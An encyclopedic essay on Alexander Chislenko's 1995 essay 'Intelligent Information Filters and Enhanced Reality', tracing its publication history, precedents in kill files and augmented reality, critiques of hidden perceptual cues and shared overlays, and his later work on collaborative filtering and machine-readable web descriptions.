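# Alexander Chislenko on intelligent information filters and enhanced reality

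## Chislenko and the online world of the mid-1990s

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko (1959–2000) was a theorist of artificial intelligence who wrote about software that would edit what people read, watch or hear. His essay "Intelligent Information Filters and Enhanced Reality", which first appeared in 1995, starts with information filters, programs that select, reorder, annotate or rewrite what a person receives. It then describes what he named Enhanced Reality (ER), the world as people would see and hear it if filters changed the signals before they reached the senses. At the time, most filters could do little more than hide a message or move it to a folder.

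Chislenko left Leningrad for Boston in 1989, according to Fandom's *Alexander Chislenko*, a fan-maintained biography. Max More and Natasha Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology on technology and the human future, list him as an AI theorist and a former researcher in the Society of Mind Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group shared its name with a book by the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who held that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. Chislenko similarly saw a person as a bundle of functions, some of which were already performed outside the body. In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, Chislenko (1997) proposed the word "fyborg", short for functional cyborg, for a biological creature with external technological extensions. His sense of self also extended beyond his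 body: "I personally identify more with my writings than with bacteria in my stomach." He regarded lecture notes and much software as implants located outside the body.

He later worked at Intelligenesis Corp., which the academic Ben Goertzel and the Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer formed in early 1997. According to the reporter John Rogers, its program Webmind was meant to draw in data from networks and turn them into a constantly changing web of linked concepts, and the company hoped to sell it to securities traders, among others.

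Chislenko first posted much of his thinking to mailing lists, especially the Extropians' list. The Extropians were technological optimists, mostly libertarian, who gathered around Max More's magazine *Extropy* in the 1990s and hoped that science would remove the limits on human life span and intelligence. Their name comes from "extropy", which More (1998) defined in *The Extropian Principles* as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

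*The Extropian Creed* dates the list to 1991, and *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney among its prominent members. In May 1999, in *Re: POLL, and collaborative filtering*, Chislenko was still recruiting Extropians for a news-filtering service, and he admitted he had hoped they would do more than wait for somebody else to build one. When he died in May 2000, Rob Sweeney (2000), a subscriber who had never met him, remembered him in *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead* as one of the more active and best-spoken people on several lists.

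### Three printings and a wrong date

*Intelligent information filters and enhanced reality* reached librarians before it reached transhumanists. The American journal *Information Technology and Libraries* printed it in December 1995 (volume 14, number 4, page 261). There Chislenko (1995) presented filtering as a way to improve communication on the Internet and placed the reshaping of perception in the distant future.

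*Extropy* ran the essay next, in its sixteenth and second-to-last issue. According to the table of contents reproduced in Reboil's *Extropy*, the issue also had short items on intelligent assistants, DNA computers and brain imaging, and Nick Szabo's article on "smart contracts", agreements that software would carry out automatically. Bitcoin Magazine's *Smart Contracts Described by Nick Szabo 20 Years Ago Now Becoming Reality* (2016) dates Szabo's article to early 1996, so Chislenko's essay appeared in the magazine then too. The British newspaper the *Observer* had put the magazine's audience, the Extropians, on its cover in March 1995. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, had introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to live forever and to privatise the oceans.

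More and Vita-More reprinted the essay in 2013 as chapter 13 of their anthology and credited it to *Extropy* 16 (1996), but their notes on contributors date it to 1997, which cannot be the year it was first published. The notes also misdate his talk on technology and the human body, assigning it to the Extro3 conference "1999". In *CONF/ORG*, a message to the Cypherpunks list for privacy activists and cryptographers, Chislenko (1996) was already looking for a free weekend for that conference in the summer of 1997. The text of the talk also bears the line "Published in Extropy Online 1997". Fandom dates the talk's web page to 18 July 1999. The compiler of the notes probably took both years from Chislenko's website, in which case 1997 would be the date of an online copy of the essay.

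Chislenko probably revised the essay over time. Near the end of the anthology version, he remarks that readers often warn him about abuse of such filters, so people must already have read an earlier version. He also mentions the "recent" Communications Decency Act, an American law against indecency online. The Senate approved the measure in June 1995 and President Clinton signed it in February 1996, so Chislenko could have written that sentence for either periodical.

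### Kill files, mail rules and toy dialects

Most online conversation in 1995 was plain text, exchanged by email, on mailing lists and on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups whose articles passed from computer to computer. Anyone could post to most Usenet groups, so readers used kill files to filter out unwanted articles. Larry Wall's 1984 Usenet reader, rn, popularized them. The user typed a pattern, such as an author's address or a word from a subject line, and paired it with a command. When the user opened a group, rn checked new articles against the patterns and marked any matches as already read, which kept them off the screen. A kill file could apply to all groups or to just one.

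The method was crude, since it could only remove an article entirely or leave it unchanged. It also failed to block unwanted posters who changed their address, or other people's articles that quoted them.

Email rules followed the same logic but allowed more outcomes, since a program could file, forward or delete a message according to its sender or subject. The most ambitious system of this kind was the Information Lens, which Thomas Malone and colleagues at MIT described in 1987. Senders filled in templates, such as a meeting announcement with separate fields for time, place and topic, and recipients wrote if-then rules that referred to those fields. A rule could therefore act on what a message was about if the sender had filled in the template. Besides blocking junk mail, the designers wanted to help people find messages they would otherwise have missed. The Brandeis University course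 notes *The Information Lens* quote their hope of helping people "find useful messages they would not otherwise have received".

Malone's group also distinguished between "cognitive" filters, which select messages by their content, "social" filters, which select them by who sent or recommended them, and "economic" filters, which select them by whether reading them is worth the cost. Chislenko's essay is mostly about the cognitive kind. Social filtering was then just becoming practical. By 1994 the GroupLens project was using readers' ratings to sort Usenet articles, and *Firefly Network* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Jean-Claude Charlet, 1998) dates the founding of Firefly, a personalisation company from the MIT Media Lab, to March 1995. Chislenko took up shared ratings from 1996, and Principia Cybernetica (2001) lists his essay on the subject in the same bibliography as the GroupLens paper.

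These systems all left the words of a message unchanged, and the programs that did change them were jokes. Since the 1980s programmers had passed around small converters that turned English into mock dialects using a fixed list of substitutions, without analysing meaning. Chislenko's essay mentions a program called Dialectizer, which produced Cockney or the speech of the cartoon hunter Elmer Fudd, and a Bible in Pig Latin, the children's code that moves the first consonant of a word to the end and adds "ay" ("Ible-Bay"). The converters nevertheless showed that a text could change between writer and reader without any effort by the writer. Chislenko pointed out that mail programs already did something similar when they decrypted a message and displayed it in the recipient's favourite fonts and colours.

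### Altered vision and the newspaper for one

The visual side of Chislenko's idea had a longer history. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland demonstrated a see-through headset that made simple line drawings appear to float in a real room. In 1992 Tom Caudell and David Mizell of Boeing published a design for a headset that would show factory workers where to lay wires. They called the technique "augmented reality", which is still the usual name for computer-generated images or sounds laid over a live view of the physical world. A year later Steven Feiner's group at Columbia University used a headset to superimpose repair instructions on a laser printer. These laboratory systems each worked in only one room and for one task. Chislenko pointed to military displays that outlined enemy tanks and radars and made them blink, and to a new video system that softened the features of a face on the screen.

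Even the phrase "enhanced reality" was in use. Eric Grimson and colleagues at MIT used it in a 1994 paper on surgery, where they laid scans of a patient's head over live video of the patient so that a surgeon could see where a tumour lay. *Information Management*, a transhumanist page of links from the late 1990s, lists Chislenko's essay under the heading "Enhanced Reality", together with a magazine article on assembly and repair and MIT's "Intelligent Room", which interpreted and responded to what people did in it. Chislenko's contribution was to use the term much more broadly, for anything from a label on a radiation source to a flying toaster in the evening sky.

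Warren Robinett came close to one part of the idea. Robinett (2016), in *Technological Augmentation of Memory, Perception, and Imagination*, looked back on views of the subject from 1991. In 1992 he published a taxonomy of "synthetic experience" that included devices for making things no human sense can detect visible, audible or touchable. Chislenko similarly suggested that people might hear ultrasound or see radio waves.

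The closest precedent was the work of Steve Mann, who had built wearable computers since about 1980 and came to the MIT Media Lab in the early 1990s. By 1994 Mann was writing about "mediated reality", in which a camera takes in the scene, a computer alters the picture, and the wearer sees only the result on a small display in front of the eyes. A see-through display like Boeing's can only add to a view, but Mann's could also remove or distort things in it. Chislenko needed this ability for some of his favourite examples, such as deleting advertisements from the street. Unlike Chislenko, Mann was building the equipment, and one use he had in mind was a visual aid for people with poor sight.

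Chislenko knew about the Media Lab's wearables by 1997. In his talk that year, he singled out Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner's "remembrance agent", which recorded what happened around its wearer and brought it up again in similar situations.

Chislenko's ideas for filtering text are comparable to those of Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's founding director, whose book *Being Digital* came out early in 1995. Negroponte imagined a software agent that would go through every newswire, newspaper and broadcast and compile a summary for a single reader, called *The Daily Me*. The agent would mainly select and condense news to suit its owner's interests. Chislenko also wanted a program that would translate a text by changing its vocabulary, its units of measurement and even its manners. He acknowledged taking part of this idea from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which has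 "sentient translation programs", and thought that some of his own proposals would have to wait for software that advanced.

Most of the essay's elements predated it, but it is hard to find anyone before 1995 who combined them as Chislenko did, using one set of personal preferences to control text, sound and sight, and who then asked how people would get on with each other if each of them perceived an edited world. At least one contemporary was thinking along similar lines about the hardware. In 2000 a member of the Extropians list recalled his own article in *Amiga User International*, from about 1995, on a light headset that would display information about nearby objects when it picked up signals from chips inside them. Greg Burch (2000) replied in *Re: Benford on Joy and the future* that Chislenko's "enhanced reality" was the best description he had seen of how such a system would work.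 Burch was hardly a neutral judge, since he was vice president of the Extropy Institute and was writing some two months after Chislenko's death.

### The quarrel over language online

In his preface to "Intelligent Information Filters and Enhanced Reality", Chislenko traces the essay to a number of Internet messages from people who wanted language standards for online discussion. Some wanted to restrict certain forms of expression, while others wanted to polish the wording of posts so that more people would understand them and fewer would take offence. Chislenko liked the goal but not the method. He wanted tools that would improve communication and also make the language of the Net "more free and diverse".

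The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over a computer network, or to display patently offensive material where minors could see it. Opponents argued that software at the reader's end could protect children without silencing adults. In 1995 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, began work on a labelling scheme based on the same approach. Authors or outside raters would label pages, and each family or school would decide which labels its software should block. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency provisions in June 1997.

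Chislenko shared the opponents' premise that control belongs with the reader, but he wanted filters to do much more than block pages. Instead of losing a page altogether, a reader could get it translated into words they could bear or understand, while the next reader got the original. This is impossible under a common standard, because every writer must suit the most easily offended or least expert member of the audience. Chislenko expected good translation filters to help "linguistic minorities" in particular, including users of Loglan, an artificial language built on formal logic. Issue 12 of *Extropy* had already carried an article by Simon Levy on logical languages as a path to "posthuman rationality".

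Moving filtering to the reader's side can make it hard to decide who is responsible for a message. Chislenko saw this problem in a joke program, "HexOn Exon", which the programmer Robert Carr wrote in response to the Decency Act. Its title mocks the bill's sponsor, Senator James Exon. The program replaced the obscene words in a message with the names of the senators responsible for the Act, and could also turn the names back into obscenities. If a sender transmits a text containing only the senators' names and the recipient's copy of the program restores the obscenities, the sender has transmitted nothing indecent, and the recipient has merely run a program on a lawful message. Chislenko concluded that it "may not be easy" to divide the rights and responsibilities for a message among the people and programs that helped produce it, but he did not say how a court should do so.

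Chislenko thought the web was already moving in the direction he wanted. The guide to HTML, the code used to write web pages, called for the "divorce of content from representation". An author should mark a line as a heading and let the reader's browser set its typeface and size. Chislenko read this as advice to concentrate on what one wants to convey and worry less about how others will perceive it. He proposed treating spelling, jargon and tone the same way.

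## The 1995–96 essay: filters for text, sight and sound

Chislenko begins with modest changes to text that a mail program of the time could almost have made. A reader might ask for British spelling in an American text, or modern spelling in an old one. The filter could convert dates and measurements, expand acronyms, leave out technical formulas and use the reader's preferred synonyms. It might also shorten the text, translate it into the reader's native language and read it aloud in the voice of a favourite actor.

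His friend Gary Bean suggested adding a "cliché translator" for sentences whose real meaning only insiders know. It would turn "that's an interesting idea" into "I have serious reservations about this". In reverse, it would turn blunt words into euphemisms. Converting spelling requires only a list of words, but translating clichés requires knowing what the speaker meant, since people who call an idea interesting sometimes mean it.

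### The record of meaning

Chislenko uses unit conversion to show how soon arithmetic alone fails. If a converter takes "a few" to mean three, it will turn "a few inches away" into "7.62 centimetres away", which is far more exact than the writer intended. A sensible translation would be "about ten centimetres away". The sentence "the temperature will be in the 80s" doesn't name a unit, so the program must work out from the context that the scale is Fahrenheit, and then find a natural way to express a range of roughly 27 to 32 degrees Celsius. A program that looks for a number followed by a unit will also change "a duck with two feet" to "a duck with 61 centimetres", when it should leave the phrase unchanged.

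Chislenko proposes settling such questions while the author is writing. The author types ordinary sentences, and a translation agent converts them "interactively", presumably by asking about doubtful phrases, into what he calls a general semantic form, an explicit record of what the author means. For the inches, the record would specify that the phrase is an approximate measurement and include whether the author insists on the original units. For the duck, it would specify that the feet belong to the bird. The system stores and sends this record in place of the sentences. A second program then turns it back into words to suit the reader's profile, which covers language, units, vocabulary, interests and knowledge of the subject. The program can also show more of the document to readers who have the expertise or the access rights.

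The two ends need not share an alphabet or a grammar, as long as the record can express the meaning. Chislenko thought human agents could handle the harder parts until software was able to. He says little about the format of the record, where most of the difficulty lies. Somebody has to decide which distinctions the format can express, and if it can't represent irony, the irony is lost for every reader.

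Chislenko thinks such a system would "most likely" make language both more varied and more uniform, and he argues from the way people already think. They can arrange their mental images however they like, as long as they can put them into a common language when they speak. As a result, languages have been fairly stable while minds have been very different. With translation software, the common standard would be the record of meaning instead of the language, so languages could become as varied as minds. Specialists separated by their terminology could read each other's work, and a small group could develop its own eccentric idiom without losing touch with "the semantic mainland".

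Sarkar (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, gives a reason to doubt the second half of this answer in a thought experiment called *Filter Babel*. Sarkar imagines a woman called Maya who reads and watches only what software generates for her. AI agents rewrite each message she receives into her preferred style, and rewrite her replies for everyone else. When a colleague mentions a documentary, she cannot tell whether they have seen the same film. Sarkar argues that words get much of their sense from shared experiences, so when people's experiences diverge, the same word comes to refer to different things. The AI's rewriting then hides the gap, and people converse smoothly while understanding each other less. This is conjecture, but Sarkar proposes testing it by pairing people who have spent a long time with personalised media, letting an AI carry their messages, and seeing whether they draw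 the same conclusions from exchanges that both thought successful.

The objection is fairly weak against the text filter alone, because Chislenko's readers get different wordings of one message about the same world, and a distance of about ten centimetres is the same for all of them. But he then lets these readers edit their view of the streets they walk down, so a perfectly translated message may refer to something that one of them has never been able to see.

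### Editing the view

The visual filters work like the mail filters, but take their input from a camera, microphone or other sensor. Chislenko expected the equipment to be a computer terminal at first, then a headset and later a brain implant. In the 1997 talk, he asked the audience to imagine "smart glasses" that process the scene before it reaches the eye.

The simplest filters are amplifiers, which enlarge small or distant objects, strengthen faint signals, or shift signals into the frequency range of human senses, so that X-rays, for example, become visible. Others convert one kind of signal into another. A person who wanted quiet could "see" noise as fog, and a driver's radar could paint red brake lights on the backs of pedestrians who were slowing down. Chislenko later added glasses that show the chemical composition of materials as patterns of colour, and a device that turns a good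 financial report into intense physical pleasure.

A third group of filters adds information to what people perceive. Text tags could name the objects in view, a skull and crossbones could mark a box that emits too much radiation, and a red aura could surround anyone who is angry. A clock or a weather map could appear on the nearest wall, and a virtual horn could sound whenever a car came up from behind. Chislenko argued that such filters could also make perception more accurate than it naturally is. They could remove mirages, or show people their mirror image unreversed, as others see them. People had learned from science about things their senses could not detect, and he thought that building this knowledge into perception might be the most important task of Enhanced Reality.

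Other filters remove or replace information. They would use the user's stated preferences or the advice of peers to delete "useless and annoying" sights and sounds, with advertisements as Chislenko's main example. They would also remove wrinkles, put smiles on faces, turn night into day and show incompetent colleagues as babies. On a videophone, a mother-in-law could become a Klingon, a warlike alien from *Star Trek*. The last group of filters adds invented things to the scene, such as northern lights, supernovas or imaginary companions. Chislenko moves from the radiation label to the babies without comment, as though they differed only in taste. Yet a skull on a box adds information about the box, while showing a colleague as a baby hides the colleague's expression, which might have been worth seeing.

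He also wanted filters for signals from inside the body. He complained that pain is a poor warning because many serious diseases cause none until it is too late, and because it draws attention to the symptom instead of the cause. He proposed "artificial symptoms" that a patient could read at a glance, such as a toenail that turns green, though he admitted that a watch would work better. For people whose bodies give no warning, he imagined an ear clip that hurts more as blood sugar rises and that the wearer cannot take off. A similar clip could make a baby cry whenever its heart readings went wrong. He joked that it would be more ethical to attach the clip to the doctor's ear. The joke touches on a real difficulty, since someone else controls a filter that the wearer cannot remove.

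### The cue that nobody notices

One of these devices works only if the user doesn't notice it, though the effects of most are visible. If a page of dense print contains the reader's name, the filter finds it first and makes it flash or move, long enough to draw the eye but too briefly for the reader "to realize what triggered your attention". A brief change of pitch does the same for sounds. The user would find Waldo, the figure hidden in the crowd scenes of children's puzzle books, as easily as they would notice a bright light, and would believe they had found him unaided.

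Chislenko called such filters "transparent", meaning that the user looks straight through them. In 1997 he called such external tools, which feel like natural functions of the brain, "pseudo implants". He granted that the filters did not have to be transparent, but he wanted them to be so that augmented perception would feel comfortable and natural for the next few generations, until machines and nervous systems merged and made such "kludgy patches" obsolete.

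This comfort has a serious drawback, because a person guided by a hidden cue feels that they chose where to look and so has no reason to ask why. If they saw a blinking outline around the object, they would know that a machine drew it and could ask. A flicker that highlights the reader's name could just as easily highlight a brand of soap, without anything in the picture being false, and the reader could not tell the difference because the cue ends before they become aware of it. Chislenko's examples are all things the user wants to find, and he never asks who decides which objects are "of potential interest".

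*Augmenting People, Places & Media* (O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues, 2023), an essay on the social harms of augmented reality, takes up that question with the example of a shopper whose glasses point out bargains. The shopper has agreed to the guidance, but the glasses may point only to one company's goods or exaggerate the discount. O'Hagan and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act, which addresses manipulation by subliminal techniques, is too narrow, because glasses can also manipulate people openly and with their consent. Chislenko's cue fits both descriptions, since the user knowingly installs the filter but cannot then perceive it at work.

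### Private illusions and shared signs

Some overlays would be visible to only one person. Chislenko imagines a truck driver who sees a "no go" sign on the windscreen in the same spot where the driver behind sees directions to Bob's house. Private overlays could also be pure fantasy. He suggests that turning unwashed Marines into singing angels would help people "reconcile their dreams with their observations". He thinks people are already good at hiding dull or bitter truths from themselves, so it wouldn't matter if they saw through the illusion.

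Other overlays would be common to a whole community. Everyone in it might see a known liar with a long nose, or see the sky darken and hear distant funeral music when they enter a dangerous district. Chislenko argues that once people can point to the nose and talk about it, it becomes part of shared, "if not objective", reality. He calls the result a "mutual reality" of common perceptions and metaphors. Shared overlays answer part of Sarkar's objection, because they give people something in common to refer to. In *Connecting Personalized Realities*, Strecker-Bischoff, Bekavac and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement, in which people choose which parts of their own edited view to share with others.

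A shared overlay can do more harm than a private one, however. A long nose that one person sees on a neighbour as a private joke becomes a punishment when the whole town sees it, and the neighbour may not know about it. Chislenko bases the nose on the person's "reputation", but he does not say who would keep the record, or how someone who stopped lying would get a shorter nose. The only complaint he foresees comes from people with naturally long noses, who object to the stereotype.

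Chislenko's one rule of caution is that people who want more control over their surroundings should choose their filters with more care. A driver needs to see what is there, and the pleasure of seeing every traffic light as green may not be worth the risk. Someone admiring the evening sky can safely add flying toasters to it. Chislenko adds that if the system that creates the illusion also takes care of all the user's real needs, the user may live in any fairy tale they like.

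The rule is sound advice for a careful user, but it covers only the risks to that user, and the driver who sees green also endangers the people on the crossing. The exception for fairy tales is harder to accept, because someone who sees only the fairy tale cannot check whether the system still meets their needs.

### Cooked food and raw data

Towards the end of the essay, Chislenko concedes that "Enhanced Perception" would be a more accurate name than "Enhanced Reality", because most of his filters change only how people perceive reality. He then plays down the difference, arguing that technology has always adapted the world to people, as cooking adapts food to the stomach and a clock adapts time to the brain.

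Chislenko based his boldest forecast on a comparison with food. In modern societies hardly anyone lives on what they can gather with bare hands and tear with their teeth, because people regard this as inefficient and unsafe, and some of it is illegal. He expected the same to happen to direct contact with "raw world" data. In the talk, he described this change in eating as "wrapping", in which a layer of technology comes to handle all or most of a function's contact with the outside. A car, for example, wraps the traveller completely, whereas a walking stick only helps a person to walk. He separately predicted that contact with "raw reality" might become as rare as eating raw meat.

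The comparison with cooked food explains how a whole society could give up unfiltered perception without anybody deciding that it should. It works less well as reassurance, because people soon feel the effects of a bad meal but may not notice a false picture, especially a pleasant one. Chislenko also leaves out the inspectors and ingredient labels that help protect people from bad food.

Chislenko wrote that people who took the glasses off would still not see things as they "are", because eyes and brains are filters too, and blind evolution built them for "jungle conditions and obsolete purposes". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the naked eye shows the plain truth. But unlike evolution, the maker of the glasses may have a commercial interest in what they show.

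He doubted that many people would take the glasses off. In his experience, which is the only evidence he offers, people readily gave up the "truth" of how a thing worked for the convenience of its interface. If the picture looked pleasing, few wanted to read the HTML behind it or listen to those who understood it. This weakens his defence of the filters, because the freedom to remove the glasses protects people only if they use it. O'Hagan and colleagues doubt that the freedom would last, and predict that people will find it as hard to do without such glasses as they now do without a phone.

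Chislenko predicted that as more programs worked directly with the record of meaning, the understanding of what information meant would move out of human brains, as storage and calculation already had. Client software would imitate "natural" human interaction for as long as there were humans to appreciate it. People would benefit increasingly from the system even as their understanding of it declined, and for a time they would still help to guide events. After that, their part in evolution would be "of little interest to anybody except humans themselves". By 1997 Chislenko thought the change was under way, with machines increasingly supplying the general structure and each human becoming "a specialized tool in the automated distributed system".

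Chislenko writes about all this cheerfully, which fits his view that a person is a bundle of functions that could exist in something other than a body. He predicts that people will use systems they do not understand, which follows easily from what he says about interfaces. He also predicts that the systems will stop needing people, or stop caring about them, but this does not follow from the first prediction and he gives no argument for it. He jokes that the whole enterprise will end up under the name "Improvement of Everything", and that immediately afterwards humans will no longer know "what constitutes an improvement". If so, they will also be unable to tell whether the growing benefits he promised them have continued.

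### Freedom of impression

Chislenko expected quarrels over filters long before that, and he treats them as comedy. A neighbour worries that someone's "re-clothing" filter removes her clothes. Parents discover that their clean-looking children appear to each other as tattooed skinheads. Nature lovers demand the return of the sun and the moon, which the logos of Microsoft and Coca-Cola have replaced, although Chislenko says earlier in the essay that filters would remove advertisements. Libertarians campaign for "freedom of impression", the right to perceive the world through filters of their choice. Drug enforcement agencies want to ban the filters as a successor to chemical drugs that does not provide "an approved perception of reality".

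The ban is perhaps less dangerous than a requirement to use a filter, which would let the state decide what everybody sees. Chislenko comes close to this point twice but doesn't develop it. He remarks that people can remove their glasses unless somebody forces them to wear them, and he predicts that raw perception may become illegal.

In the talk, Chislenko asked who should have the right to control how a person perceives things. He asked whether people may see their neighbours as pigs, or naked, and whether they may demand that strangers' filters erase them from view. He left all of these questions open. The last is especially awkward for him because he had already proposed such erasure in the essay. Under the name "Privacy-Enhanced Reality", he suggested that filters should hide a person's body and possessions from unauthorised observers as a standard feature, so that anyone could be "effectively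 invisible". This requires the observer's software to obey the person observed, but Chislenko also recommends freedom of impression, which requires it to obey the observer. The two rights conflict whenever one person looks at another who would prefer not to be seen.

O'Hagan and colleagues face the same conflict in arguing for "perceptual human rights". They distinguish what a person may alter in their view of the world from who may alter it for them. In one example, someone wears a virtual rainbow to show support for LGBTQ+ people, and a bystander sets their own glasses to remove it or replace it with an opposing message. The bystander is only choosing what to see, but the wearer's message no longer reaches them. The researchers suggest that some overlays should perhaps count as real, so that nobody may edit them out. They do not settle which ones, and call for researchers and lawmakers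 to agree on this before the glasses become common.

Chislenko's readers often raised a more basic worry, that people would use these tools to manipulate others and force perceptions on them. He agreed that powerful new technology could be very dangerous in the wrong hands. He wrote that history was full of attempts to make people look at the world "through the wrong glasses", and that safeguards were "more than important". But he proposed none, explaining that any idea complex enough to protect the world from such disasters would not fit into an essay that his contemporaries would take the time to read. He would clean his own glasses and watch events. A complete scheme might well have needed a book, but he could have proposed a partial one in a sentence, such as requiring every filter to visibly mark whatever it changes, which would have ruled out his own hidden cue.

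## 1996–1999: shared ratings and a web that knows its content

The filters in the 1995 essay mostly follow one person's instructions. The user has to foresee and describe what they will want to see or avoid, and the program has to interpret each message well enough to apply the instructions. Chislenko had mentioned in passing that a filter could also use advice from peers. By September 1996 he was working at Firefly on a way to do this, which he called automated collaborative filtering. It predicts what a person will value from the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble theirs.

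### Predicting one reader's taste from the ratings of others

Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described how this could work on Usenet. After reading an article, a reader rated it from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym. A server collected the ratings and predicted how other readers would rate the same article. Those readers' software displayed the prediction beside the subject line or used it to sort the articles. The only instruction to raters was to "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article".

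Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have all rated three messages, and Ben and Cat have also rated a fourth that Ann has not opened.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cat | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The server first calculates how closely Ann tends to agree with each of the others. All three readers average 3 over the shared messages. Ann's marks differ from her average by +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's differ from his by +1, 0 and −1. The server multiplies these differences in pairs and adds the products, giving 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. To keep the result between −1 and +1, it squares each reader's differences, adds them up, multiplies the two sums and divides by the square root, √(8 × 2) = 4. Ann's correlation with Ben is therefore +1. The same calculation for Ann and Cat gives −8 ÷ 8, or −1.

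The correlations then serve as weights:

prediction = Ann's average + [sum of weight × (rating − rater's average)] ÷ [sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs]

Ben's 5 is 2 above his average, so it adds 2. Cat's 2 is 1 below her average, but her weight is −1, so it adds 1. The prediction for Ann is 3 + (2 + 1)/2 = 4.5. A plain average of the two marks would be 3.5 for everybody, whereas this formula gives 4.5 to Ann and 1.5 to a reader whose past marks match Cat's.

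Ben counts as agreeing perfectly with Ann although his marks are milder, because correlation measures only whether two people's marks rise and fall together. Three shared messages are too few to trust, since two strangers could easily match on three by chance. Resnick and colleagues knew that an earlier study of five people reading newswire stories had found hardly any correlation between the readers. They replied that a larger group might contain better matches, and that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. Their servers therefore kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup.

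Their evidence was slight. Four people at the University of Minnesota tried an early version, and all four said that the predictions came to match their interests fairly well after a slow start. The group soon dropped a busy newsgroup about films because nobody was willing to read a quarter of each day's articles. This points to a weakness in the incentives, since everyone does better by waiting for others to read and rate first. Later readers will also open an article that the first few overrated and correct its rating, but if the first few underrated it, the people who would have liked it may never look.

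One remedy was to stop asking for ratings. Heylighen (2001), in *Collaborative Filtering*, pointed to Amazon, which treated each purchase as a sign of preference and listed other books that the same customers had bought. A website could likewise treat each page a visitor opened as a sign of preference. This saves people the work of rating, but it doesn't show whether they liked what they chose, and people sometimes regret what they buy or open. GroupLens, by contrast, had asked readers to rate articles after reading them.

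Firefly applied the method to entertainment and then to the web. Pattie Maes, who had helped develop its software at MIT, gave the online magazine Edge the example of a Boston restaurant guide that drew on the opinions of diners with similar tastes. In December 1996 Chislenko announced a test version of a service on My Yahoo! that recommended websites and like-minded people. A reader named Dale Thorn replied that he had tried Firefly and called it "a waste."

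### People as semantic sensors

Chislenko set out his theory of such systems in an essay called "Automated Collaborative Filtering and Semantic Transports". His 1997 talk on technology and the body explains the term "semantic transports". It describes three layers of transport, with each new layer solving a problem created by the one before. Physical transport moves people and goods. Once there are enough goods and places, people no longer know what to send where, so they need signal transport, such as the telephone or the Internet, to carry news of what is available. Eventually there are too many signals. Specialists don't know each other and use different terms, and their ideas develop in what he calls "reproductive isolation", like animals on separate islands. The third layer, semantic transport, would use the meaning of information to decide who should receive it and what to store.

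He thought search engines and collaborative filtering were early examples. At an advanced stage, people might act as "semantic sensors" who judge the meaning and value of things, while machines organise the flow of knowledge around the world. Resnick and colleagues favoured the same division of labour because readers can judge an article's quality and easily handle synonyms, ambiguous words and context, which confused the software of the time.

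Ratings therefore avoid the hardest problem in the 1995 essay, which is explicitly recording what an author means. The server can recommend the fourth message to Ann without this record because Ben and Cat have already understood the message. But Ben's rating of 5 preserves almost nothing of what he understood, so although it can help decide who should receive a message, filters that translate or rewrite the message still need the record of meaning.

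A semantic transport chooses the address for each delivery, while a lorry or a telephone line uses the one the sender gives. The people who set the semantic transport's criteria therefore have a power that hauliers lack. Chislenko (1996) recognised this early in *JP Barlow, democracy and ACF*, a response to a *Wired* article by John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for freedom online. Barlow blamed American television for filling politics with trivial issues because they kept people watching the advertisements. Chislenko asked whether collaborative filtering would improve public discussion or produce "personalized glues" that kept each viewer on the couch longer than television could, watching better-targeted advertisements.

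Chislenko expected "business-as-usual", in which companies would pursue money and the social effects would follow by accident. He thought these effects would be "somewhat beneficial - this time". The only reason he gave was that he was living in a lucky period when careless development happened to turn out well. A day later, he raised the problem on another mailing list as a practical question from inside a company. He asked how a business could protect its profits and secrets while letting academics and the public discuss which parts of a new system for distributing knowledge should be open.

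The objection Chislenko heard most often was that filters would end serendipity, the lucky discovery of things nobody was looking for. Chislenko (1997), in *TECH: Filtering, push, and serendipity*, replied that chance is the best way to find gems only until something better comes along. He added that people who object to roads can still walk: "Nobody takes your other tools away." This reply is incomplete, because once most people drive, shops move to the ring road and walking gets harder. Finding things to read without recommendations could also get harder once writers start writing with recommendations in mind.

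His better reply was that a filter need not look for people with similar interests. Teachers might ask for whatever students find hard or boring, researchers for problems that have puzzled their colleagues, and anyone could ask for a random selection. Ann's server could do something similar by reversing the weights, so that it showed her what Cat liked. This approach also responds to a fear Resnick and colleagues raised, that rating systems would split the "global village" into isolated tribes. They hoped that people would belong to several groups at once and carry good ideas between them. But Chislenko's version depends on users asking for unfamiliar material, and a teacher cannot tell from a single mark from 1 to 5 whether students found an article boring or difficult.

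### Descriptions that machines can read

By the middle of 1997 Chislenko wanted to apply the idea to the whole web. In *Semantic Web vision paper* (Chislenko, 1997), he complained that the web "doesn't know what it carries and for what purpose", and that users could not specify what they wanted from it. He proposed giving people, documents, events and goods for sale structured descriptions that programs could read. A concert's description would give its time, place and price in standard fields. Links would state whether one document translated, reviewed or updated another, and whether one person was another's friend, employer or teacher.

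Readers' interests would have descriptions too. A restaurant database could register for notice of every new restaurant in Boston, and a web page could register for notice of changes to the pages it linked to. This extends the Information Lens from one office to the world, and it still depends on people filling in the fields. One of Chislenko's examples labels "02Dec1959", apparently his own birthday, as a date, and he points out that a program still can't tell what the date refers to. He hoped for more from XML, a language for defining such labels that the World Wide Web Consortium was then developing. He also accepted that different communities would classify things differently, and suggested services to "negotiate" between their schemes.

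Chislenko expected that with public formats, services would compete on how well they processed knowledge, "not on hoarding it as it often happens now". He thought this would do for knowledge what opening local markets had done for trade. A newcomer with a better recommendation method could start work at once, without first persuading a million people to describe themselves again.

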